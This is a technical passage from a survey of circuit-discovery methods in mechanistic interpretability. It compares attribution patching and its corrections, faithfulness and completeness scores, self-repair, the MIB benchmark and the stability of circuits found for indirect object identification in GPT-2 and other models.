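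A ratio can be informative where a slope is zero. For the ceiling in the saturating model, the ratio is $4/8 = 0.5$, so each head again scores 2. RelP requires no intermediate steps and uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as EAP.

On 100 IOI prompt pairs, RelP's scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested nodes, and one of the rules they list holds attention weights constant, which would be a serious problem for edges because it blocks every route through a query or key. An edge-level method using that rule would give a score of zero to the edges from S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries, and to the edge between a previous-token head and an induction head.

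*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that addresses a form of redundancy inside attention. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and nearly 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position's score shifts its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores are suppressed.

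The gradient shows the same thing. For attention weights $s$ and scores $a$,

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to the weight on position $k$. Here $g$ is 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions cancel each other, and the third has almost no weight, so the gradient for the first score is close to zero. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights. If they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum gives $0.4 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0) = 0.08$, leaving aside a constant factor, and the score is no longer hidden.

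GIM also holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Suppose an input of 3 produces both a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimates through the query and the key are 180 each, or 360 in total. Halving the gradients reduces each estimate to 90, so the total is correct. In a graph with split inputs, the query and key inputs are separate edges, and ablating either one alone would remove the full 180. GIM divides the credit at an AND gate, much as EAP-IG does at an OR gate.

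Edin and colleagues used these modified gradients in EAP and reported the best overall results on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark. However, GIM corrects only certain operations, so it would still give both heads of the saturating model a score of zero if an MLP layer caused the ceiling.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from the patched component itself. They measured this response by the curvature of the metric, meaning how quickly its gradient changes. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse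 than no correction.

They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that output, the corrected estimate is

$$\delta^\top \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

The method differentiates the gradient along $\delta$ to get a Hessian–vector product (HVP), which avoids building $H$ itself. When $\delta$ is large, the method can split it into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$.

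The table gives errors for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The errors in the last column come from integrating the gradient for one head at a time while keeping the other heads clean. With enough steps, this method would recover the exact patching effect.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
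|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too slow |

The correction works well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, but a single step more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M, where the change is too large for the expansion to approximate well. On factual prompts, errors remain above 40% even with five steps. The two tasks aren't fully comparable, since the IOI corruption swapped names while the factual one replaced a word with a random token. Still, accurate scores on IOI don't guarantee accurate scores on factual prompts.

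Such an error can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 small, patching head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the published IOI circuit, had an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit limited to 26 heads, the size of the published one, would exclude it. One HVP step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

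Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a warning score, which was 1.32 for this head. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch directly than for confirming that the remaining estimates are accurate.

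Zhang and Wang attribute the method's speed to computing one Hessian–vector product for all components together. On GPT-2 small, scoring every edge took 1.6 seconds with EAP and 5.8 seconds with one-step HVP. However, a product for all changes at once gives component $i$ the correction

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j,$$

which includes its interactions with every other component $j$. The formula and error bounds in the paper apply to the component's own term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$, and isolating that term requires a separate product for each component. Anyone using the correction should check which of the two their software computes.

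More accurate estimates of single patches don't solve the problem of redundancy. In the saturating model, the curvature at the clean prompt is zero, so the corrected scores are still 0, which is correct for heads patched one at a time. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM did significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.71% on IOI in GPT-2 small. This is because the tests measured each head's individual effect, while GIM is designed to account for components changing together.

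### Small contributions and a fixed edge budget

Once every edge has a score, the tester must choose how many to keep. Unlike ACDC with a simple threshold, a ranking can produce a circuit of any size. But a budget chosen for a compact circuit will leave out part of a distributed one, even if every score is exact. In the sum model, a budget of four edges gives a logit difference of 1.6, and tiny errors in the scores determine which four heads are kept.

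A distributed circuit's effect is split among more edges than nodes, so individual edges contribute less. Suppose ten early heads each send an equal signal to each of ten later heads, and the later heads together add 4 to the logit difference. Each head accounts for 0.4, as does each of the ten edges from the later heads to the logits, but each of the 100 edges between the two groups accounts for only 0.04. A circuit limited to the ten highest-scoring edges would include only the edges to the logits. The later heads would then receive only corrupted inputs, so the circuit would recover none of the behaviour. With 50 edges, it would recover 40%, and it would need all 110 to recover everything.

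IOI shows signs of the same imbalance. Syed and colleagues found that edges leaving the name movers and negative name movers had clearly negative or positive scores, while scores for edges leaving the four earlier classes of heads centred on zero. If only a few edges are kept, they will therefore tend to come from the end of the circuit rather than from the steps that detect the repeated name.

Errors in the estimates make small contributions still harder to find. Most of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are irrelevant to any one task. If errors gave 1% of those a score above 0.04, about 300 irrelevant edges would rank ahead of the 100 real ones in the example. Raising the budget would then add mostly irrelevant edges before it added the missing part of the circuit.

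Choosing edges by their place in the graph can help. Hanna and colleagues start from the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge whose receiver is already in the circuit. Every edge then has a route to the output, but its sender may still lack any clean input. They remove these edges before testing, which reduced some of EAP's circuits for verb agreement from 100 or 200 edges to none. Reported circuit sizes should therefore count only the edges left after this pruning.

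*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sorts the edges and uses binary search to find the smallest number that reaches a target score, instead of fixing the number in advance. A distributed circuit can therefore be as large as the target requires. But binary search assumes that adding edges never lowers the score, and adding edges from heads like the negative name movers does lower it. This is another reason to report scores for a range of circuit sizes.

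## Scoring a discovered circuit when components can replace each other

After a method returns a circuit, a tester usually runs the circuit alone and compares it with the full model. When components replace or oppose one another, a circuit can match the full model perfectly while leaving out half the mechanism. The tester therefore also needs to know what the model can do without the circuit.

### Scores above 1 and misleading scores of 1

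The normalised faithfulness introduced earlier,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

puts a circuit $C$ on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model $M$. Here $m$ is the logit difference. If it is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully ablated model and 2 for the circuit, the score is $(2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75$.

The score can exceed 1. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference and a fourth subtracts 2, as a negative name mover might, so the full model's logit difference is 4. Suppose also that each head contributes nothing when ablated.

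| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 1 |
| Three helpful | 6 | 1.5 |
| Two helpful | 4 | 1 |
| Two helpful and the opposing one | 2 | 0.5 |

The circuit with two helpful heads lacks half of the mechanism, yet it gets a perfect score because the effects of the two missing components cancel out. Adding the opposing head makes the circuit more complete but halves its score.

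Scoring prompts separately can expose the problem. If the opposing head subtracts 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the circuit with two helpful heads scores 0.8 and 1.33. A tester should average the distances from 1, which are 0.2 and 0.33 here. Averaging the scores would let errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### What removing the circuit adds

Faithfulness can't detect that a circuit is missing a redundant component or a backup. In the saturating model, where either of two heads can reach the ceiling alone, a circuit scores 1 whether it includes one head or both. A backup writes nothing while the main head works, so adding it to the circuit doesn't change the score either.

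To find such omissions, a tester can ablate the circuit and score the rest of the model:

$$r(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the circuit is complete, $r$ should be close to 0. This check is a special case of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to IOI, in which the whole circuit is removed. In the table, head B is a backup for head A.

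| Model | Circuit | $f$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | One head | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating | Both heads | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | A's edge to the logits | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | A with all its outgoing edges | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | Both heads with all their outgoing edges | 1 | 0 |

An edge-level test can easily miss the backup because, as in the ACDC example, cutting only A's edge to the logits leaves B inactive. A tester looking for backups should therefore ablate the circuit's nodes as well as its edges. A high $r$ in the node test contradicts a claim that disabling the circuit would disable the behaviour, but not a claim about how the model normally computes the answer.

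As with ACDC's circuit for IOI, a low $r$ may only mean that the ablation broke the model. The tester should therefore compare the result with the effect of removing other edge sets of the same size, including some of highly ranked edges.

### Self-repair and the hydra effect

Compensation also makes a single component look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.5 because later components make up the other 1.5. The measured effect is then only a quarter of the head's direct contribution. Among IOI's name movers, the compensation was almost complete.

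Patching only an attention head's path to the logits, with other components frozen, measures the head's direct effect. Ablating the head and letting the rest of the model recompute measures the effect that remains after other components compensate. A tester should report both, because a large gap between them shows that compensation occurred.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed that when they ablated a whole attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output to compensate. They studied factual recall, so the problem isn't limited to IOI. Ablating a layer typically affected only a few later ones, so a tester can look for the compensating components by comparing the outputs of later layers before and after the ablation.

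McGrath and colleagues found that components compensate for removed ones even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training and might be expected to teach models spare components. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. This could produce some of the compensation, because these layers would suppress that token less when removing a component weakens it. The negative heads in the IOI circuit compensate in a similar way when the name movers are removed.

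Some repair occurs without backup components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identifies the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, as one cause. Suppose the components' contributions to the logit difference total 40 before division by 10, giving 4. If one head supplies 10 of the 40, removing it would leave 3 if the divisor stayed at 10. But if removing the head also shrinks the stream so that the divisor falls to 9, the result is $30/9 = 3.33$. The smaller divisor repairs a third of the damage, although no other component changes its output. A search for backup edges would correctly find none in this case.

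### Searching again after removing a circuit

If a model has a second circuit for the same behaviour, removing the first and repeating the search might find it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tried this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task about animacy, the distinction between living or intentional beings and things. A model should favour words for people, such as "officer", after "The victim was examined by the", and inanimate causes after "The victim was blinded by the". The metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

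The smallest circuit found with EAP-IG that was at least 85% faithful contained 1.74% of the connections between components in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 7–13% in the other three models. A few connections were essential. Ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model, while ablating any of the other tested sets of 20 from the top 200 left it at 0.58 or more.

Punzo and colleagues then deleted the whole circuit from the graph and ran the search again. In a separate test, they deleted only the top 20 connections.

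| Model | Edges in the circuit | Its faithfulness | Best new circuit, whole circuit removed | Best new circuit, top 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,188 | 0.86 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42,230 | 0.92 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12,570 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28,099 | 0.86 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

No replacement came close to working, which is good evidence against a separate, compact route from input to output that the same search could have found. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might still appear with a different objective or different data, or might need many more edges.

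A second search can also miss a backup that depends on an edge removed with the first circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring in these circuits, and a backup in a later layer may need the information it carries. If one early edge feeds both heads of the saturating model, removing that edge along with one head makes the other head useless, so the second search will find nothing even though the heads are interchangeable.

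Wang and colleagues found IOI's backup name movers by knocking out only the name movers, which left the earlier steps running. If they had disabled those steps too, the backups would have received no signal about the repeated name, and the search could have missed them. A tester looking for replacements should therefore remove one step at a time and search again after each removal.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

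Scores at a single circuit size are hard to compare, because one method may do better at 100 edges and another at 1,000. Mueller and colleagues addressed this in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). In its circuit track, each method produces a series of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

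The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is higher, and therefore better, for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model, so a method also needs to include components that harm the answer to get a good CMD. A method that recovered nothing with up to half of the edges, and then improved linearly to 1, would have a CMD of $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, which is about what random circuits score.

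The table gives CMD on IOI. The node-level methods rank components, and when a circuit includes a component, the benchmark counts all of that component's outgoing edges.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
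| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

EAP-IG does well in all four models. Real patching does surprisingly badly in Qwen, although it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few prompts, because the method is slow, or that the effects of ablating edges one at a time don't predict the effect of ablating many together. In their model with a known IOI circuit, real patching ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of input embeddings ranked the true edge higher 81% of the time.

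CMD depends little on compact circuits, because circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of the range. A method for GPT-2 small would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP's, if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges (about 650) but matched the model perfectly from 5% (about 1,600). The faithfulness curve below 5% is more informative for finding a circuit the size of the published one. Neither score penalises a missing backup, because both are calculated from $f$.

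The benchmark's leaderboard is open to new methods, and in 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop used it for a shared task. Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods, tested on IOI sentences with names and objects absent from the public data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported these CPR scores on IOI, with some of the benchmark's own methods for comparison:

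| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |
| Filtered edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| Whole-path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | – | – |

The method with the best CPR on GPT-2 small averaged the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. The filtered method repeated the estimates on resampled prompts, dropped edges whose effects changed sign, and reserved part of each circuit for edges that help the answer. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, about as good as the best earlier methods. Whole-path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that the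 best method depends on the metric.

Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of exactly 1, so a CPR far above 1 does not indicate accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits in Gemma had an average faithfulness of 3.20. They favoured the right name much more strongly than Gemma does, as expected if they left out opposing components.

EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 in GPT-2 small implies a CMD of at least 0.85, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. But its reported CMD is 0.03, so the two scores must come from different selections of edges, presumably ranked by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect for CMD. A tester who reports both scores should say how they chose each set of circuits.

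The circuit track has no simple factual recall task, and the closest substitute is a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. In Llama 3.1 8B, EAP-IG's CMD was 0.01 on IOI but 0.11 on the easier questions and 0.22 on the harder ones. A very low CMD on IOI therefore doesn't guarantee a low CMD on tasks that depend on stored knowledge.

### Agreement with the known IOI heads

Agreement with a reference circuit should be scored separately. *Precision* is the share of a method's chosen heads that belong to the reference circuit, and *recall* is the share of the reference circuit's heads that the method found.

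Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured faithfulness and agreement for six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used their software library, CircuitKIT, with one random seed, and compared each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. The six algorithms include EAP-GP, a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to suit the model; IBCircuit, which learns a mask; and CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model.

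| Algorithm | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads in top 15 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 s |

CD-T's circuit was highly faithful, but its top 15 components included none of the known heads. Twelve of the 15 were MLP layers, which could not count as matches because Wang and colleagues left MLP layers out of their analysis. The lack of matches is therefore poor evidence that CD-T was wrong. ACDC's two matches are close to the 1.4 expected from random choice. Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to the test, which converted ACDC's edges into a fixed number of nodes, rather than to the search itself.

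The faithfulness scores were also measured on much larger circuits than the top 15. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same setting kept 371 of 528 components (70%). A circuit that large can contain most of a mechanism whatever its top 15 are, so high faithfulness with no agreement is less surprising than it looks. In Gemma 2 2B, an EAP-IG circuit had a perfect faithfulness score with corrupted values but performed only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. A separate EAP-IG run in GPT-2 small kept 46 components, and that circuit scored 0.97 with corrupted values and 0.33 with zeros.

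Agreement with a published circuit also depends on how many heads are listed. In "Beyond Patching", Zhang and colleagues compared the heads ranked highest by their paraphrase-based method, spectral circuit analysis, with the published IOI circuit. The top ten all belong to that circuit, giving a precision at ten of 1.0, whereas ten heads chosen at random would include about two. But the circuit has 26 heads, so recall is only 38%, and EAP-IG did equally well with a list of ten.

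The methods differ in the rest of the ranking. Average precision, which measures how early the reference heads appear across the whole list, was 0.694 for spectral circuit analysis and 0.86–0.89 for EAP and its variants. The spectral method placed the name movers at an average rank of 2.3 and the S-inhibition heads at 5.8, so these two classes filled most of its top ten. It fell behind between ranks 15 and 50, where the EAP methods found induction and duplicate-token heads that it missed.

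In Seth and colleagues' comparison, the top 15 heads found by the EAP methods were also mostly name movers and S-inhibition heads. Short lists of heads, like circuits limited to a few edges, therefore tend to leave out the heads that detect the repeated name.

Total recall can hide a serious gap in a discovered circuit. A method that missed only the two previous-token heads and the three duplicate-token heads would have a recall of 81%, despite missing one whole route for detecting the repetition and the first step of the other. A method that missed only the eight backup name movers would have a recall of 69%, although its account of the normal computation might be nearly complete. Recall for each class of heads would show that the first omission is more serious.

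## Testing whether a discovered circuit is unique and stable

A circuit that passes every test so far may be one of many that would pass. A second search might return mostly different edges just because the random seed or the names in the prompts changed. A tester needs to know how much the edges vary between searches, and whether the variation reflects anything about the model.

### When faithfulness cannot choose

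*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the smallest case. The input is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0. The table gives the outputs of the full model and of every circuit except the empty one, which always outputs 0.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
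| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on normal inputs. Only the circuit with both components is complete, but requiring minimality rules it out and leaves a tie between A and B. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie.

Intervening on single components identifies the right circuit. If the tester sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to IOI would also work, since the full model still gives the right output without A.

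Adding an intervention can rule out circuits that fit perfectly but can't add any. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. A tester who has measured only faithfulness should report that either component is enough, not that A is the circuit.

### Searching for a second circuit

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for alternatives in GPT-2 small by penalising overlap with circuits that earlier runs found. It builds on DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges and tests the circuit with everything else set to zero. DiscoGP gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, and the sigmoid $\sigma(l_e)$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the edge becomes more likely to stay. If $R$ is the set of edges already found and $E$ is the set of all edges, the next run minimises its usual objective plus a multiple of

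$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The optimiser can still reuse an old edge, but only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

On IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both predicted the right name on 100% of the test sentences, but they shared only 96 edges, an edge overlap of 4.1% (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). On eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

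The two circuits share roughly twice as many edges as expected by chance, though the researchers describe their 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges. Most of the difference between the two circuits is due to the penalty. Two runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%.

Node overlap was much higher, at 64.2%. But each circuit used about 70% of all nodes, and two random sets that large would overlap by about 54%. Node overlap is therefore weak evidence that circuits this spread out are similar, and it doesn't show that they work the same way.

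The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that GPT-2 small contains several mechanisms for IOI, all active when it runs normally. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. In the A-or-B example, B still works after A is removed. Here, either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or setting so many edges to zero disrupts the rest of the model. The results don't show two independent routes to the answer in either case.

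They also ran the search 20 times. With the penalty, the circuits had about 930 edges each and an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. The researchers take this as evidence that the circuits have no common core.

However, requiring an edge to appear in every run is a strict test. If each run has a 90% chance of finding an edge, that edge has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The circuits also overlapped more than the 11 edges common to all of them would suggest. Together they used 7,382 distinct edges, whereas 20 random sets of the same size would cover about 14,300. Reporting the share of runs that select each edge would be more informative than counting the edges found in every run.

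### Seeds, names and visiting order

Other methods give unstable results even without an overlap penalty. ACDC removes edges one at a time and visits the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied this order on IOI while keeping the threshold at 0.00398. For Edge Pruning, which learns a mask by gradient descent, the study varied the random seed and compared a task loss that rewards only the right answer with the usual KL divergence from the full model's output.

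| Method | Setting | Edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, head order varied | Corrupted values | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, head order varied | Zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, seed varied | Task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, seed varied | KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

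About half of an average ACDC circuit stayed the same in every order tested when corrupted values were used, but only about a seventh did with zeros. Anyone who reports a single ACDC circuit should therefore state the order used and ideally give results for several orders.

EAP has no random seed and doesn't visit edges in any order, since it estimates every edge's effect from the same few passes. But its circuits changed when the researchers changed only the names in the IOI sentences, and the circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. This is what one would expect from a ranking, where the top few edges score clearly higher than the rest but many lower edges have nearly equal scores, so small differences between prompts decide which of them are kept.

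Changing Edge Pruning's objective from the task loss to the KL divergence raised the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits from 0.064 to 0.340. The KL circuits were larger, but that explains almost none of the increase, because random circuits of their size would have an overlap below 0.01.

The researchers consider this stability misleading because they think the KL divergence makes the method keep edges that matter for the model's other predictions and not for the task. That may be partly true, but the A-or-B example suggests another explanation. The task loss checks only whether the right answer scores highest, while the KL divergence compares the probabilities of more than 50,000 tokens. Fewer circuits meet this stricter requirement, which is also more appropriate if the claim is that a circuit reproduces what the model does.

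### The argument from superposition

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common. It relies on *superposition*, by which the researchers mean here that many edges add their effects together in the same space. If each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ makes a fixed contribution $J_e$ to the output, the circuit's total effect is

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} J_e.$$

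The rest of the argument is a matter of counting:

1. Divide the range of each output number into small cells of width $\delta$.
2. Count the circuits of a given size. If there are more circuits than combinations of cells, at least two circuits must share a combination, so their outputs differ by at most $\delta$.
3. If a combination contains enough circuits, two of them must also have few edges in common.
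4. If the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, differences this small can't change which answer wins.

In the sum model, ten heads each add 0.4 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. Any five heads give a logit difference of 2, so there are 252 equally good five-head circuits, and each shares no heads with the circuit made of the other five. If the test sets everything outside the circuit to zero and measures only accuracy, a single head is enough. Ten non-overlapping circuits then have perfect accuracy, but none describes how the model reaches a logit difference of 4.

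As a proof about real models, though, the argument has a serious gap, because it assumes the faithfulness it is supposed to establish. Counting shows that two circuits must agree with each other, but they could agree on the wrong output. The proof rules this out by assuming that every circuit's logits stay close to the full model's, an assumption most random circuits would violate. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that effects add linearly, so it doesn't cover components that saturate.

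The counting step covers only tests with a limited number of outputs. GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ possible circuits with 1,000 edges. If each output number has 100 cells, these circuits outnumber the combinations of cells for up to about 950 numbers, such as one logit difference on each of 950 prompts. The proof counts only one removable term per component, or 156 in this model, which lowers the limit to about 22 numbers. A KL test involves more than 50,000 numbers on a single prompt, so the argument doesn't guarantee that alternative circuits would pass it, though a search could still find some.

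### A circuit with three edges

The smallest circuit in the study shows how much accuracy can miss. The researchers took the 11 edges that all the penalised IOI circuits shared, which were still more than 90% accurate on their own, and tried every smaller combination. They arrived at three edges in a chain:

- from the input to the first MLP layer
- from that layer to the value of head 10.7
- from head 10.7 to the logits

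With everything else set to zero, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In the full model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, so it is strange that an entire circuit for producing the correct answer relies on it.

The wiring suggests an explanation. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head attends equally to every position in the sentence. It still lowers the score of any name it attends to. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower "John" about twice as much, which leaves "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the circuit answers by counting names. The head's usual effect on the answer has reversed because zero ablation removed the signals that normally direct its attention.

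High accuracy under zero ablation shows that a set of edges can separate the two names, but not that the model uses those edges to do so. A test of the full output would probably reject this circuit, because a head that only lowers the scores of names would not lead the model to predict a name. Repeating the test with corrupted values instead of zeros would restore most of the head's usual inputs and show whether the result depends on the zeros.

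The researchers use the three edges to argue that the model has no essential components. Removing any one edge from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or above, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below chance. This pattern is hard to explain if the edges matter only as a chain, because removing one would already break the chain. The damage from removing two must involve other routes through the model, or a more general disruption caused by the zeros.

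When the researchers barred all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It did find accurate circuits when they searched separately on sentences that name the indirect object first and on those that name the subject first. They conclude that the edges seem essential only when IOI counts as one task. But each half is also an easier task, because a circuit can succeed by using position alone. Wang and colleagues mixed the two orders to prevent this.

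### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches return different edges, but they interpret this in almost the opposite way. They ran ACDC on the copying task described earlier under five prompt conditions, one for each of four word-frequency ranges, from rare to common, and one that mixed all four. They used three prompt samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

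Circuits from the same frequency range had an average edge overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different ranges overlapped slightly less, by 0.01 to 0.03. Someone comparing only edges could conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

The functional tests did not support that conclusion. When the researchers tested a circuit on prompts from another sample in the same frequency range, its accuracy was 99% to 102% of the original. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency range kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the others.

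In Pythia 1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four of the five closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit, as it did in every model except the smallest. The models evidently had a shared core, but requiring edges to appear in all five conditions was too strict a test to find it. For the same reason, the 11 edges that all 20 IOI circuits share may understate their common structure.

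Tests like these need a positive control, because a method that never detects a difference would make all circuits appear equivalent. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. Six models learned both rules, and separate ablations indicated that they used different components for each. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

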